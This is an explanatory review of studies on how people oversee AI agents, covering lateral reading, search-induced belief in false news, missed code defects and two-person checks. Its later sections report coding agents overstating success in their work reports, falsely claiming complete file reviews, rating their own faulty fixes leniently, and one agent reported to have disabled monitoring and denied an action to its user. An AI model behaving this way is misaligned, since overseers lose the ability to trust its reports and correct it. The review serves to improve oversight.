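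Acting on the warning was unusually easy in this task because the evidence was in the picture, so participants only had to look at the cells again. Someone overseeing an agent can reread a payment note and learn nothing new about the supplier's bank account. Vicente and Matute note that in earlier research, people who knew about an AI's limitations still followed its wrong advice, and suggest that stronger measures than a simple message may be necessary.

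The simulated AI also failed in the same way every time, so the researchers could have told people exactly which samples to watch for. They did not test this cue, which would have been much better than a general warning, at least until someone updated the AI.

### Fact-checkers who left the page

Professional fact-checkers, like overseers, have to judge material whose author may be trying to look reliable. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared ten fact-checkers with ten PhD historians and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Participants thought aloud while they judged live websites, and they could click on anything, open new tabs and search.

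One task was to compare articles about bullying from two American medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organisation of pediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article argued against programmes that focus on particular groups of bullied children, but nothing about the page looked unprofessional.

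All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60 per cent of the students chose the College.

The fact-checkers left the College's page after an average of 32 seconds to find out who ran it. One spent eight seconds there before searching for the organisation's name. He read about the split on Wikipedia and returned to the article a little over a minute later. He then noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" and recognised it as a coded reference to gay students, among others. He said he would never have known this from the article alone, so the phrase was a useful cue only after he had looked elsewhere.

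Wineburg and McGrew use the term *lateral reading* for opening new tabs to learn what others say about a page. *Vertical reading* means staying on the page and looking up and down it for signs of quality.

Most historians and students read vertically. Nine students never left the College's page. One of them liked its bullet points and lack of adverts, and another thought the .org address might mean that the government had funded it. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the references at the end of the article as a good sign. Most of the references led to academic journals, but two led to Yahoo News blogs and one to an online dictionary.

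The second task was about minimumwage.com, a website that argues against raising the minimum wage. Its "About" page names the Employment Policies Institute, a "nonprofit research organization", but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the website and the institute. In the third task, participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against job protections for teachers in California.

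| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judgement of the Academy's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Judgement of minimumwage.com, before a hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Quality of the answer about the lawsuit (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to answer about the lawsuit | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

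Checking elsewhere saved the fact-checkers time on the first two tasks, because they skipped most of the text. They found the firm behind minimumwage.com in about three and a half minutes, while the historians who found it took six. On the lawsuit, the fact-checkers were slightly slower than the others. Many students took the name from the first site that gave it, even if that site belonged to one side of the dispute. Fact-checkers read the search results before clicking on any, which Wineburg and McGrew call *click restraint*, and then confirmed the name in a second source.

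The groups were small, so the differences between them may depend heavily on who happened to take part. Two of the historians read laterally and did about as well as the fact-checkers. In Poynter (2017), Wineburg defended the sample as suitable given how few professional fact-checkers and academic historians there are, and said the aim was to extract principles from experts that others could learn.

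A more serious difficulty is that fact-checkers also knew which publications were partisan, how search engines rank results and how organisations disguise their funding. The study can't show how much of their success came from this knowledge and how much from leaving the page. In the minimum wage task, the scores also depended directly on finding out who was behind the site, so they don't show who was best at judging whether its article about Danish wages was true.

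### The CRAAP test

American colleges often taught students to evaluate pages with checklists, which is quite different from what the fact-checkers did. The best-known checklist, the CRAAP test, comes from the library of California State University, Chico. Its letters stand for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, and students answer questions about a page under each heading. Other checklists that Wineburg and McGrew found had 10 to 30 questions.

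Their main objection is that the answers are easy to fake. Anyone can name an author, add references, correct the spelling and register a .org address. Minimumwage.com had an "About" page and linked to a story in the *New York Times*, and the institute behind it had official charitable status. A student could tick many of the boxes and end up trusting the site more. None of the fact-checkers worked through a list of questions before searching.

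Students can also complete much of the test without looking elsewhere, for example by copying the author's qualifications from the author's own biography. Lateral reading requires them to leave the page. It also takes less time, which matters because few people will spend 15 minutes on questions about one website.

Wineburg and McGrew suggest that checklists could make students more vulnerable to deception, but they did not test this. Nobody in their study had just learned the CRAAP test, and a student with that training might have done better than one with no method.

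### Can ordinary students learn to read laterally?

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on students at a large public university that admits almost anyone who applies. Four instructors each taught at least one civics class that included lateral reading (136 students in total) and one that didn't (94 in total).

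Students in the lateral reading classes learned to look for trusted coverage of a claim, find the original source, investigate whoever published it, and start again if the search went nowhere. They had six class sessions and three homework assignments. Before and after the lessons, all the students judged four pieces of online content and explained their reasons.

Some of this content was more trustworthy than it looked, so a student who had merely become more suspicious would have been wrong about it. One news story correctly reported that a school district had armed its students with rocks, and a photograph of beetles stuck to the roof of a dog's mouth was also fairly trustworthy. The unreliable items included a cancer clinic's article about treating patients with baking soda and a photograph of flowers supposedly mutated by the Fukushima nuclear accident.

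Before the lessons, hardly anyone in either group searched elsewhere and reached the right conclusion. Afterwards, the groups were very different:

| Type of content | Searched and judged correctly: taught | Searched and judged correctly: not taught |
|---|---|---|
| News story | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Science or medical article | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Claim by a campaign or industry group | 14.2% | 1.2% |

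After adjustment for homework and other factors, the odds of searching and judging correctly were 36 times higher for the taught students. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 185, mainly because so few of the other students did it. The odds ratio makes the lessons sound more effective than they were, because taught students did this on only about one problem in four on average, and 39 per cent never did.

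The scoring also favoured the taught students. To get full marks, a student had to search and reach the right conclusion. A student who judged the content correctly only by looking at it received one point out of four. The results therefore show that students learned to use the method and that some used it successfully, but not how many more right answers the lessons produced, or whether the benefit came from rejecting false content or accepting true content.

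Knowing about media in general helped much less. Before the lessons, students correctly answered 74 per cent of questions about topics like bias in the news. Yet only 7 per cent of the students searched and judged correctly on even one of the four problems. People can evidently know that sources may mislead them without checking those sources.

People may also think they check more than they do. At the start, students said they used lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often" for school work. Among those who took the lessons, the students who later used it successfully did not report using it more than the other students did. An employer who asks overseers whether they verify an agent's work may therefore learn little from the answers.

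Younger students can learn the method too. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 high school students who had six one-hour lessons over three months in the public schools of Lincoln, Nebraska, with 228 who had their usual government classes. The students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online content. The researchers say they deliberately limited the course to a few essential skills, such as finding out who is behind a claim and whether they have a conflict of interest (Honolulu Civil Beat, 2025).

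This trial assigned the lessons at random, so it is stronger evidence than a comparison of classes that instructors happened to teach. But according to an early report in Education Week (2020), the researchers randomized whole schools, and only six of them. With three schools in each group, one unusually good or bad school could affect the result.

A much larger Canadian programme taught lateral reading to 2,278 middle and high school students. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues report in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* that the students used it more afterwards, though only 316 were in classes with a matched control group.

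In the university and Nebraska trials, the students who didn't learn lateral reading had ordinary civics or government lessons. A fairer comparison would teach one group the CRAAP test and another lateral reading, spend equal time on both, and count misses and false alarms separately. The evidence that people can learn to check elsewhere is good, but the evidence that this works better than an equally well-taught set of cues is much weaker.

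### When searching makes people believe false news

Telling people to look something up can also backfire. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, some false or misleading. They encouraged or required some participants to search online first. They classified each article by the most common verdict among six professional fact-checkers.

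In the first experiment, participants saw articles less than 48 hours old. Searching made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true, a relative increase of 19 per cent. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Belief in false articles rose by 7.1 points. Of those who had correctly called an article false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false.

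The researchers thought the articles might have been too recent, since fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear. But when new participants judged the same articles three to six months later, searching still raised belief by 6.6 points. Searching also raised belief in false articles about COVID-19 by 6.7 points, even though reliable outlets were constantly reporting on the pandemic.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles from low-quality sources, but it had no consistent effect on belief in true articles from mainstream ones. Participants therefore became more trusting of low-quality sources in general, whether the article was true or false. Warnings can have the opposite effect and make people more suspicious. Neither shift is better judgement, because people who are more trusting reject fewer true articles but also believe more false ones.

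One likely cause is a *data void*, a topic on which a search engine finds little reliable information. Low-quality publishers often copy stories from each other, so a false claim can appear on many sites that seem to confirm it. They also repeat distinctive phrases, and searching for one of these mostly turns up pages by people who use it. Reliable outlets may never have covered the story.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers used a browser extension to record participants' search results. The rise in belief was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality sources. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who got poor results may have differed in other ways, such as how they worded their searches.

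One of Wineburg and McGrew's historians ran into the same problem. She suspected that someone was behind minimumwage.com, so she opened a new tab and searched for "minimum wage.com". The whole first page of results came from the organisation she was investigating. Adding the word "conservative" didn't help, and she went back to reading the site's own research without having found any independent evidence.

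### What makes a search help

In Japan, by contrast, searching reduced belief in a false claim. Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?*, asked people to find out whether more than 20 per cent of welfare recipients were Zainichi Koreans, long-term residents of Korean origin. The true figure was about 1.7 per cent. Participants searched for five to ten minutes, and a control group researched an unrelated claim about online shopping. Among those who researched the welfare claim, 25.6 per cent believed it, compared with 37.9 per cent of the control group.

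People who disliked South Korea benefited most, with belief falling from about 50 per cent to 26 per cent, although the researchers had expected them to look for support for their prejudice. Searching also made participants' feelings towards South Koreans slightly colder. Only 510 of the 1,032 people assigned to a group finished the experiment, though the two groups remained similar.

The kind of claim may explain much of the difference. The Japanese participants were checking a single number, which published government statistics contradicted. The American participants had to judge whole articles, often on niche topics, where there might be no reliable page to find. The Japanese participants also had to search for at least five minutes. But Kobayashi and colleagues tested only one claim in this experiment, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

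Neither team taught its participants how to search. Many companies also tell staff to "verify" something without teaching them how. The students in the lateral reading trials learned to investigate the publisher as well as the claim, and to start again when they got stuck. This training might protect them from data voids, but none of these experiments tested trained students on the kind of recent, obscure falsehoods that misled the Americans.

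An overseer of an agent may face a data void most of the time. The web has many pages about a national organisation of doctors, but probably none about whether a packaging supplier changed its bank last week. If the overseer copies a phrase from the agent's explanation into a search engine, the agent has in effect chosen the search terms, and the results may include the same pages that misled it. If the search turns up nothing reliable, the overseer still doesn't know whether the payment is genuine and has to call the supplier.

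## What must a check do to expose a wrong agent action?

Calling the supplier doesn't always expose a fraud. Suppose the overseer asks only whether the supplier sent an invoice for €18,400. The criminal copied a real invoice, so the supplier truthfully says yes, and the overseer approves the payment to the wrong account. The evidence was independent of the agent, but it wasn't revealing, because the supplier would have given the same answer if the account number had been right.

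### The steps of a successful check

A check that stops a wrong action has four steps:

1. Name what could be wrong. The account might not belong to the supplier.
2. Obtain revealing evidence. The overseer asks which account the supplier uses.
3. Read the evidence correctly. If the supplier gives the old number, the overseer shouldn't assume that the person on the phone hasn't heard about the change.
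4. Act on it. The overseer rejects the payment and removes the false number from the supplier file, or next month's payment may go to the criminal.

The check fails if any step fails. An overseer who completes each step 90 per cent of the time, given that the earlier steps succeeded, completes all four only 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Whoever writes the procedure can do the first two steps in advance by naming the risk and choosing the evidence. The overseer still has to interpret the result and act on it.

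### A refund that the code ignored

A sensible test can fail to expose an error, as a billing task from the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows. An AI agent wrote code to calculate what each member of an organisation owed. Approved charges should add to the total, refunds should reduce it, and cancelled charges should have no effect. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges.

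With some invented amounts, four possible tests give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved charge of 40, cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved charge of 40, refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Approved charge of 40, refund of 15 | 25 | 40 |

Only the tests with a refund expose the error. The test with the cancelled charge checks a real requirement, and a careful person might well choose it, but the faulty code passes because it handles cancellations correctly.

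The equal refund is the better test because its result is easier to read. A member who has been refunded in full should owe nothing, so 40 is obviously wrong. With a refund of 15, someone who hasn't worked out the answer beforehand may see 40, remember entering 40, and move on. Writing down the expected result before running a test makes this mistake less likely.

As with a cue, a passed test is weak evidence if most wrong outputs pass too. Suppose 10 per cent of outputs are wrong and all the correct ones pass. If the test catches four out of five errors, an output that passes has only about a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If every wrong output passes, that chance stays at 10 per cent, however many times the overseer repeats the test.

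### Where 71 checks broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and had a hidden defect in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. The code had to pass a built-in test before they could submit it. Code with a hidden defect always passed this test, but the instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functionality.

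The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a hidden defect, and traced how far each check got:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What happened in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Any checking beyond the built-in test | 65 of 71 | 6 relied on the built-in test |
| A check aimed at a relevant risk | 40 | 23 had only generic checks; in 2, the participant fixed the defect without a targeted check |
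| Revealing evidence | 35 | 5 had checks aimed at a different risk |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 | 5 participants misread the evidence |
| Defect fixed | 26 | 4 attempts to fix it failed |

Including the two fixed without a targeted check, participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39 per cent.

Most participants checked something, but many chose checks that could not expose the defect. For 29 of the 43 defects that survived, no one tested a relevant risk. Typical generic checks were rerunning the example supplied with the task and asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the code was supposed to treat them alike. The participant tried an input that mixed them, and the code failed.

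Participants fixed 26 of the 40 defects where they had aimed a check at a relevant risk. Better programmers may be more likely both to choose good tests and to understand the results, so this doesn't prove that teaching people to aim checks better would help them fix more defects. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

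The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing error, but only one fixed a timetable error in which the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Finding it required an example with back-to-back classes. A standing rule to test exact boundaries would have covered this case, unlike a rule to test refunds.

### Confidence, time and the effect of a visible failure

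In 34 of the 43 cases (79 per cent) where participants left a defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence across all 43 cases was almost as high as when they had fixed the defect.

Time was a better guide to whether participants fixed the hidden defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62 per cent compared with 43), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But finding a defect creates more work, so some of the extra time may be a result of success rather than its cause. Requiring everyone to spend 11 minutes might therefore help much less than these averages suggest.

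Participants completed two rounds of three tasks, and between rounds the researchers showed them how their first solutions had done. They fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They did some additional checking in about 91 per cent of tasks in both rounds, but in the second round their checks addressed a relevant risk more often (63 per cent of tasks, up from 50) and they recognised more of the defects (54 per cent, up from 31).

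The gain is encouraging for training with feedback, but practice alone might explain it, since every participant saw their results. Only the rises in recognition and fixing were statistically significant. Dissanayake and colleagues also warn that differences between the tasks and their order may have contributed.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after one that had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers regard this as suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure.

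The tasks were short and the defects planted, and the researchers caution that people may behave differently in real projects. The participants' job was also easier in one respect than that of most overseers of agents, because they could try the code on any example they liked. An overseer can't send a trial payment of €18,400 to see who receives it. Checking a real action often requires evidence from a bank, a supplier or a colleague, so choosing a check that reveals nothing wastes more than a few seconds.

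### Does it help to suggest what people should check?

If people mainly fail by looking in the wrong place, an obvious remedy is to tell them where to look. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of help in *Confirmation bias*. Participants chose between two answers to difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI model's own answer was usually but not always right. It was right for 75 per cent of the questions.

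In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after consulting GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for as long as they liked. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 per cent before they consulted the model to 71 per cent afterwards, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the answers it gave when asked directly.

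Those who read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, but tests showed no clear overall benefit. The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong, perhaps because they gave people a specific reason to doubt it. This result came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs confirmation.

Participants in this study had no outside sources. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which they answered correctly although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer in the conversation. In 40, the participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. That method would not work on a model that made the same mistake consistently.

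The second study allowed much more thorough checking. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasons, then researched it online for about 20 minutes without other AI tools. Half also received research guidelines, a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they investigate.

| Group | Correct answers |
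|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its guidelines and research | 73% |
| Research only, without AI (10 people) | 73% |
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | 75% |

The difference between the two main groups was not statistically significant. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidelines did slightly but significantly worse (72 per cent compared with 74). This disadvantage disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, who could earn $15 for each correct answer and were told more clearly that they could spend longer. That might be because of these changes or because the group was smaller.

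Participants each did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question, and on average scored no higher than someone who accepted every answer. The research even made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one may have made the conclusion seem more reliable.

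In the group without AI, two of the ten members got 90 and 88 per cent right, higher than anyone in the main groups, but two others got only 50 and 58 per cent. The group was too small to show whether seeing an AI answer first makes people worse at research, and its members weren't randomly assigned.

### Guidelines written by the model under review

These results are weak evidence against procedures. Everyone in the main groups researched the answers, so the study didn't compare a procedure with no procedure. Participants could also ignore any guidelines that didn't seem useful.

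Above all, the guidelines came from the model whose answer they were meant to test. Experts judged that only about 40 per cent of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. One question asked for the Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, so looking up the two differing words was a useful test, and GPT-4 recommended it. But two of its other four suggestions were to check phrases that appeared in both options, which could not show which option was better, just as a cancelled charge could not reveal the refund error.

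There is no particular reason to expect a model to direct anyone to a mistake it hasn't detected. A fairer test of procedures would use steps from someone who knows the subject and hasn't seen the model's answer. The later conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026) restricts its conclusions to the simple methods and settings it tested.

The study is stronger evidence against the common practice of giving people an AI answer and telling them to research it, because time, money and access to the whole web were not enough.

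### What an agent leaves out of its report

An overseer who reads an agent's summary also depends on the agent to point out what matters. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions from thousands of real sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. An AI model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even when it only had to list general types of action, such as reading or editing a file.

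Omissions in a report aren't necessarily a fault, since a summary has to leave things out. But reports omitted about as much when a person later had to correct the work as when nobody did, so a brief report was not a warning sign. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done.

Agents' reports of their work can also be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37 per cent. They also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unfounded after users challenged them. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated its success.

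Many of the misleading reports described work that had really happened. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but the changes had gone to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. An overseer could have confirmed that the tests passed and the service was healthy without discovering either error. Checking where the changes had gone and which version was running would have revealed them.

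Agents also misreport how thoroughly they have checked things. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve AI models collections of files to review, such as the code of a payment service or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for the model to process at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

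By this lenient standard, agents covered every file in only 32 per cent of 1,140 runs. In the incomplete runs, they disclosed the gap about a fifth of the time, explicitly claimed a complete review 53 per cent of the time, and didn't mention the gap in the rest. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that had covered every file.

Asking the agent may not expose a wrong action either. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported that an agent had falsely denied to its user something it had done.

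A log is more reliable than the agent's own report because the software around the agent records it as the agent acts. The log can show whether the agent opened a file, but not whether it understood the contents. Similarly, a record of a payment request cannot show who owns the account.

### Asking the agent to check its own work

Several programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study asked the agent to check its code or write tests for it. This can find mistakes, but it isn't independent verification, and AI models seem to be particularly lenient towards work they have just produced.

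Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write fixes for software problems and rate whether the fixes were correct. Models that saw the fixes in a new conversation rated a working fix above a faulty one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 89 per cent when they rated a fix in the same reply they wrote it in, and to 92 per cent when they rated it in a later reply. The ratings rose mainly for faulty fixes. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably help.

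*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar gap: models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they seemed to be someone else's. Adding a word that signals second thoughts after the model's output removed most of the gap, so the models could often find these errors but did not start checking for them.

An overseer can avoid some of this leniency by opening a new conversation and pasting in the work without the agent's explanation. However, the model may still misunderstand the task in the same way. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that code and tests based on the same misreading can agree and both be wrong. For example, an agent that thinks refunds work like cancellations will write a test that expects a charge of 40 and a refund of 40 to leave 40, and the faulty code will pass it.

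*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a real case in which a model wrote a program to calculate how a material hardens under strain, but misinterpreted one of the material's properties. The model used the same misinterpretation to work out the expected results for its tests. The program passed them all, then failed four of five checks that the researchers had prepared separately. The model's tests were even weaker evidence than the simple ones that raters wrote for themselves in the RLHF experiment, because the model's expected results contained the same error as the program.

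A second AI system can do better if it has the log and clear instructions. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compared each claim in an agent's report with the log and looked for specific kinds of misreporting, such as crediting a result to the wrong version. It found 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. When the same underlying model was given the same report and log but asked only to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its alarms were correct.

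The more successful checker had both a list of likely errors and a set method, so the comparison doesn't show which helped more. But the result fits that of the programmers, who achieved little when given only a general request to check.

A checker with access to the log can still miss unsupported claims. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, an AI model that checked agents' claims against logs accepted 37 of 63 claims that a human coder had found unsupported, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Both systems also tested only whether the agent had described its work accurately. An agent that paid €18,400 to the criminal's new account and reported the payment accurately would pass.

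### Source documents, passages or an AI explanation

Overseers can't read everything, so the form of the evidence they get matters too. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms. In the experiment, 162 members of the public saw AI answers to questions about three articles on endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three paragraphs that a search program had selected from it, and the third saw an AI model's explanation of the answer.

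| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Verdicts that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time for a correct verdict | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The overall accuracy of the three groups did not differ significantly, but the averages imply that people with explanations missed about 60 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with about 26 per cent for those with the article and 19 per cent for those with passages. They made up for it by rejecting only about 2 per cent of the right answers, compared with 9 and 16 per cent. The explanations had mainly made them more likely to accept answers, and their confidence did not reflect the misses.

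The study's design put the explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might have done less harm. Participants also had little at stake, and professionals who know the material might be harder to persuade.

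The answering model did not write the three passages used as evidence. The search program used the words of the answer to find them, so a wrong answer could influence which passages appeared, but people could still see that the text didn't support it. Similarly, an overseer of an expenses agent could see the relevant lines of the hotel bill beside the amount claimed, instead of the agent's reasons for the amount.

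Passages may work less well when an answer combines information from several places. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. For example, a few lines of a hotel bill can confirm the total, but an overseer has to look through the whole bill to check whether the agent left out a refund.

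## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

A company that doesn't trust one overseer to catch every error can add another. Hospitals have two nurses check certain drugs, software teams review each other's code, and the European Union's AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications. In a 2026 trial with nurses, the second person caught about a third of the errors that one nurse alone would have missed. If the two had been fully independent, the second would have caught two thirds.

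### What the two-person and four-eyes rules require

The strictest version applies to nuclear weapons. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, at least two people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Both must have passed vetting and know the task, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action. The rule guards against honest mistakes and rogue insiders. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* gives the same two purposes.

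The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires members of a two-person team to stop a wrong action at once and report it. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and neither can a guard at the entrance and a worker inside. It is a violation for a lone person to have the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if no tampering occurs.

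The equivalent in business and public administration is the *four-eyes principle*. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) describes it as requiring at least two people to conduct a piece of business. In a payments department, one employee might enter a transfer and another release it. This makes it harder for an employee to pay a friend's company, and gives the second employee a chance to notice a mistyped amount. But the second employee may see only what the first one entered, whereas the nuclear rule requires both people to be present.

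A second person guarding against an insider has to refuse to join in, and watching the first person closely helps. But following the first person's reasoning can make it harder to catch a slip, because the second person has to notice something the first one missed.

### How much two independent reviewers should catch

Suppose each reviewer misses a share *q* of errors, and that an error the first reviewer misses is no harder than usual for the second. The chance that both miss it is *q* × *q*, so:

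share caught by at least one reviewer = 1 − *q*²

If two reviewers make mistakes independently and each catches 70 per cent of errors, together they would catch 91 per cent. False alarms also accumulate. If either reviewer can reject an output, and each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good outputs, the pair rejects 19 per cent of the good outputs.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested this with a task meant to resemble reading mammograms. Participants searched 320 noisy images for a rare target, the letter E. About 20 people worked alone and 40 in pairs, and the second member of each pair did not see the first one's marks.

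People working alone found 39.8 per cent of the targets, so the formula predicts that pairs would find 63.7 per cent. The pairs found 70.9 per cent. They beat the prediction because their members individually found somewhat more than the people working alone, which may have been chance. Applied to the pair members' own results, the formula predicts 72.6 per cent, very close to the pairs' actual result. Pairs also raised more false alarms than people working alone, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6.

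### The trial with 82 nurses

Nurses checking medicines matched the formula much less closely. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) discusses a randomised simulation that her team published in March 2026. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs across 41 two-hour sessions. They checked some sets of medicines alone and others by *independent double-checking*, in which each nurse separately checks details such as the drug and the dose. They had 640 chances to detect a planted error.

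| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Prediction for two independent nurses | Errors caught by double-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |

For all nurses together, a single nurse missed 33.7 per cent. If two nurses' misses were independent, both would miss 11.4 per cent (33.7 per cent squared). Double-checking actually missed 22.3 per cent, so the improvement was only about half of what independence would have produced.

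Experienced nurses came close to the prediction, but early-career nurses gained nothing measurable. Their drop from 73 to 67 per cent could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't show that double-checking made them worse. After adjustment, the plausible range ran from a 14 per cent fall in detection to an 11 per cent rise, all below the 27 per cent rise the formula predicts. The formula assumes that both partners are equally good, which may not have been true of every pair.

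Double-checking also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. Suppose a second check of an agent's payments added as much time per payment and caught the same extra share of errors. For 1,000 payments, 5 of them wrong, it would take an extra 83 hours and catch about half an error more on average (5 × 0.114 = 0.57). That could be worthwhile for very large transfers but hardly for small expenses.

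### Errors that both reviewers miss

Even reviewers who never speak to each other can miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and each reviewer misses 10 per cent of them. The other half are hard, and each reviewer misses 60 per cent. A reviewer then misses 35 per cent overall, and the simple formula predicts that a pair will miss 12.25 per cent. But the pair actually misses 1 per cent of the easy errors and 36 per cent of the hard ones, an average of 18.5 per cent. In general:

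share missed by both = (average *q*)² + variance of *q*

The variance measures how much errors differ in difficulty. In this example it is 0.25², or 6.25 per cent, which equals the shortfall. The more errors differ in difficulty, the less a second reviewer adds, even when both reviewers work honestly.

Some medication errors are much harder to catch than others. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted two mistakes in a simulated emergency. Nurses assigned to single checks noticed a wrong vial 54 per cent of the time but a wrong weight-based dose only 9 per cent of the time. With double checks, they noticed the vial every time and the dose 33 per cent of the time. Both results are better than the formula predicts (79 and 17 per cent), but only 43 pairs took part, and the dose error was caught by just 7 of the 21 double-checking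 pairs and 2 of the 22 single-checking pairs.

According to *Independent Double Checks*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), whether a second person catches an error also depends on its cause. ISMP distinguishes random lapses, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by the working environment, such as misreading a badly designed label. A second person will rarely make the same miscalculation but could misread the same label. This may be why Cymek's pairs did so well, since overlooking a letter in a noisy image is largely a lapse.

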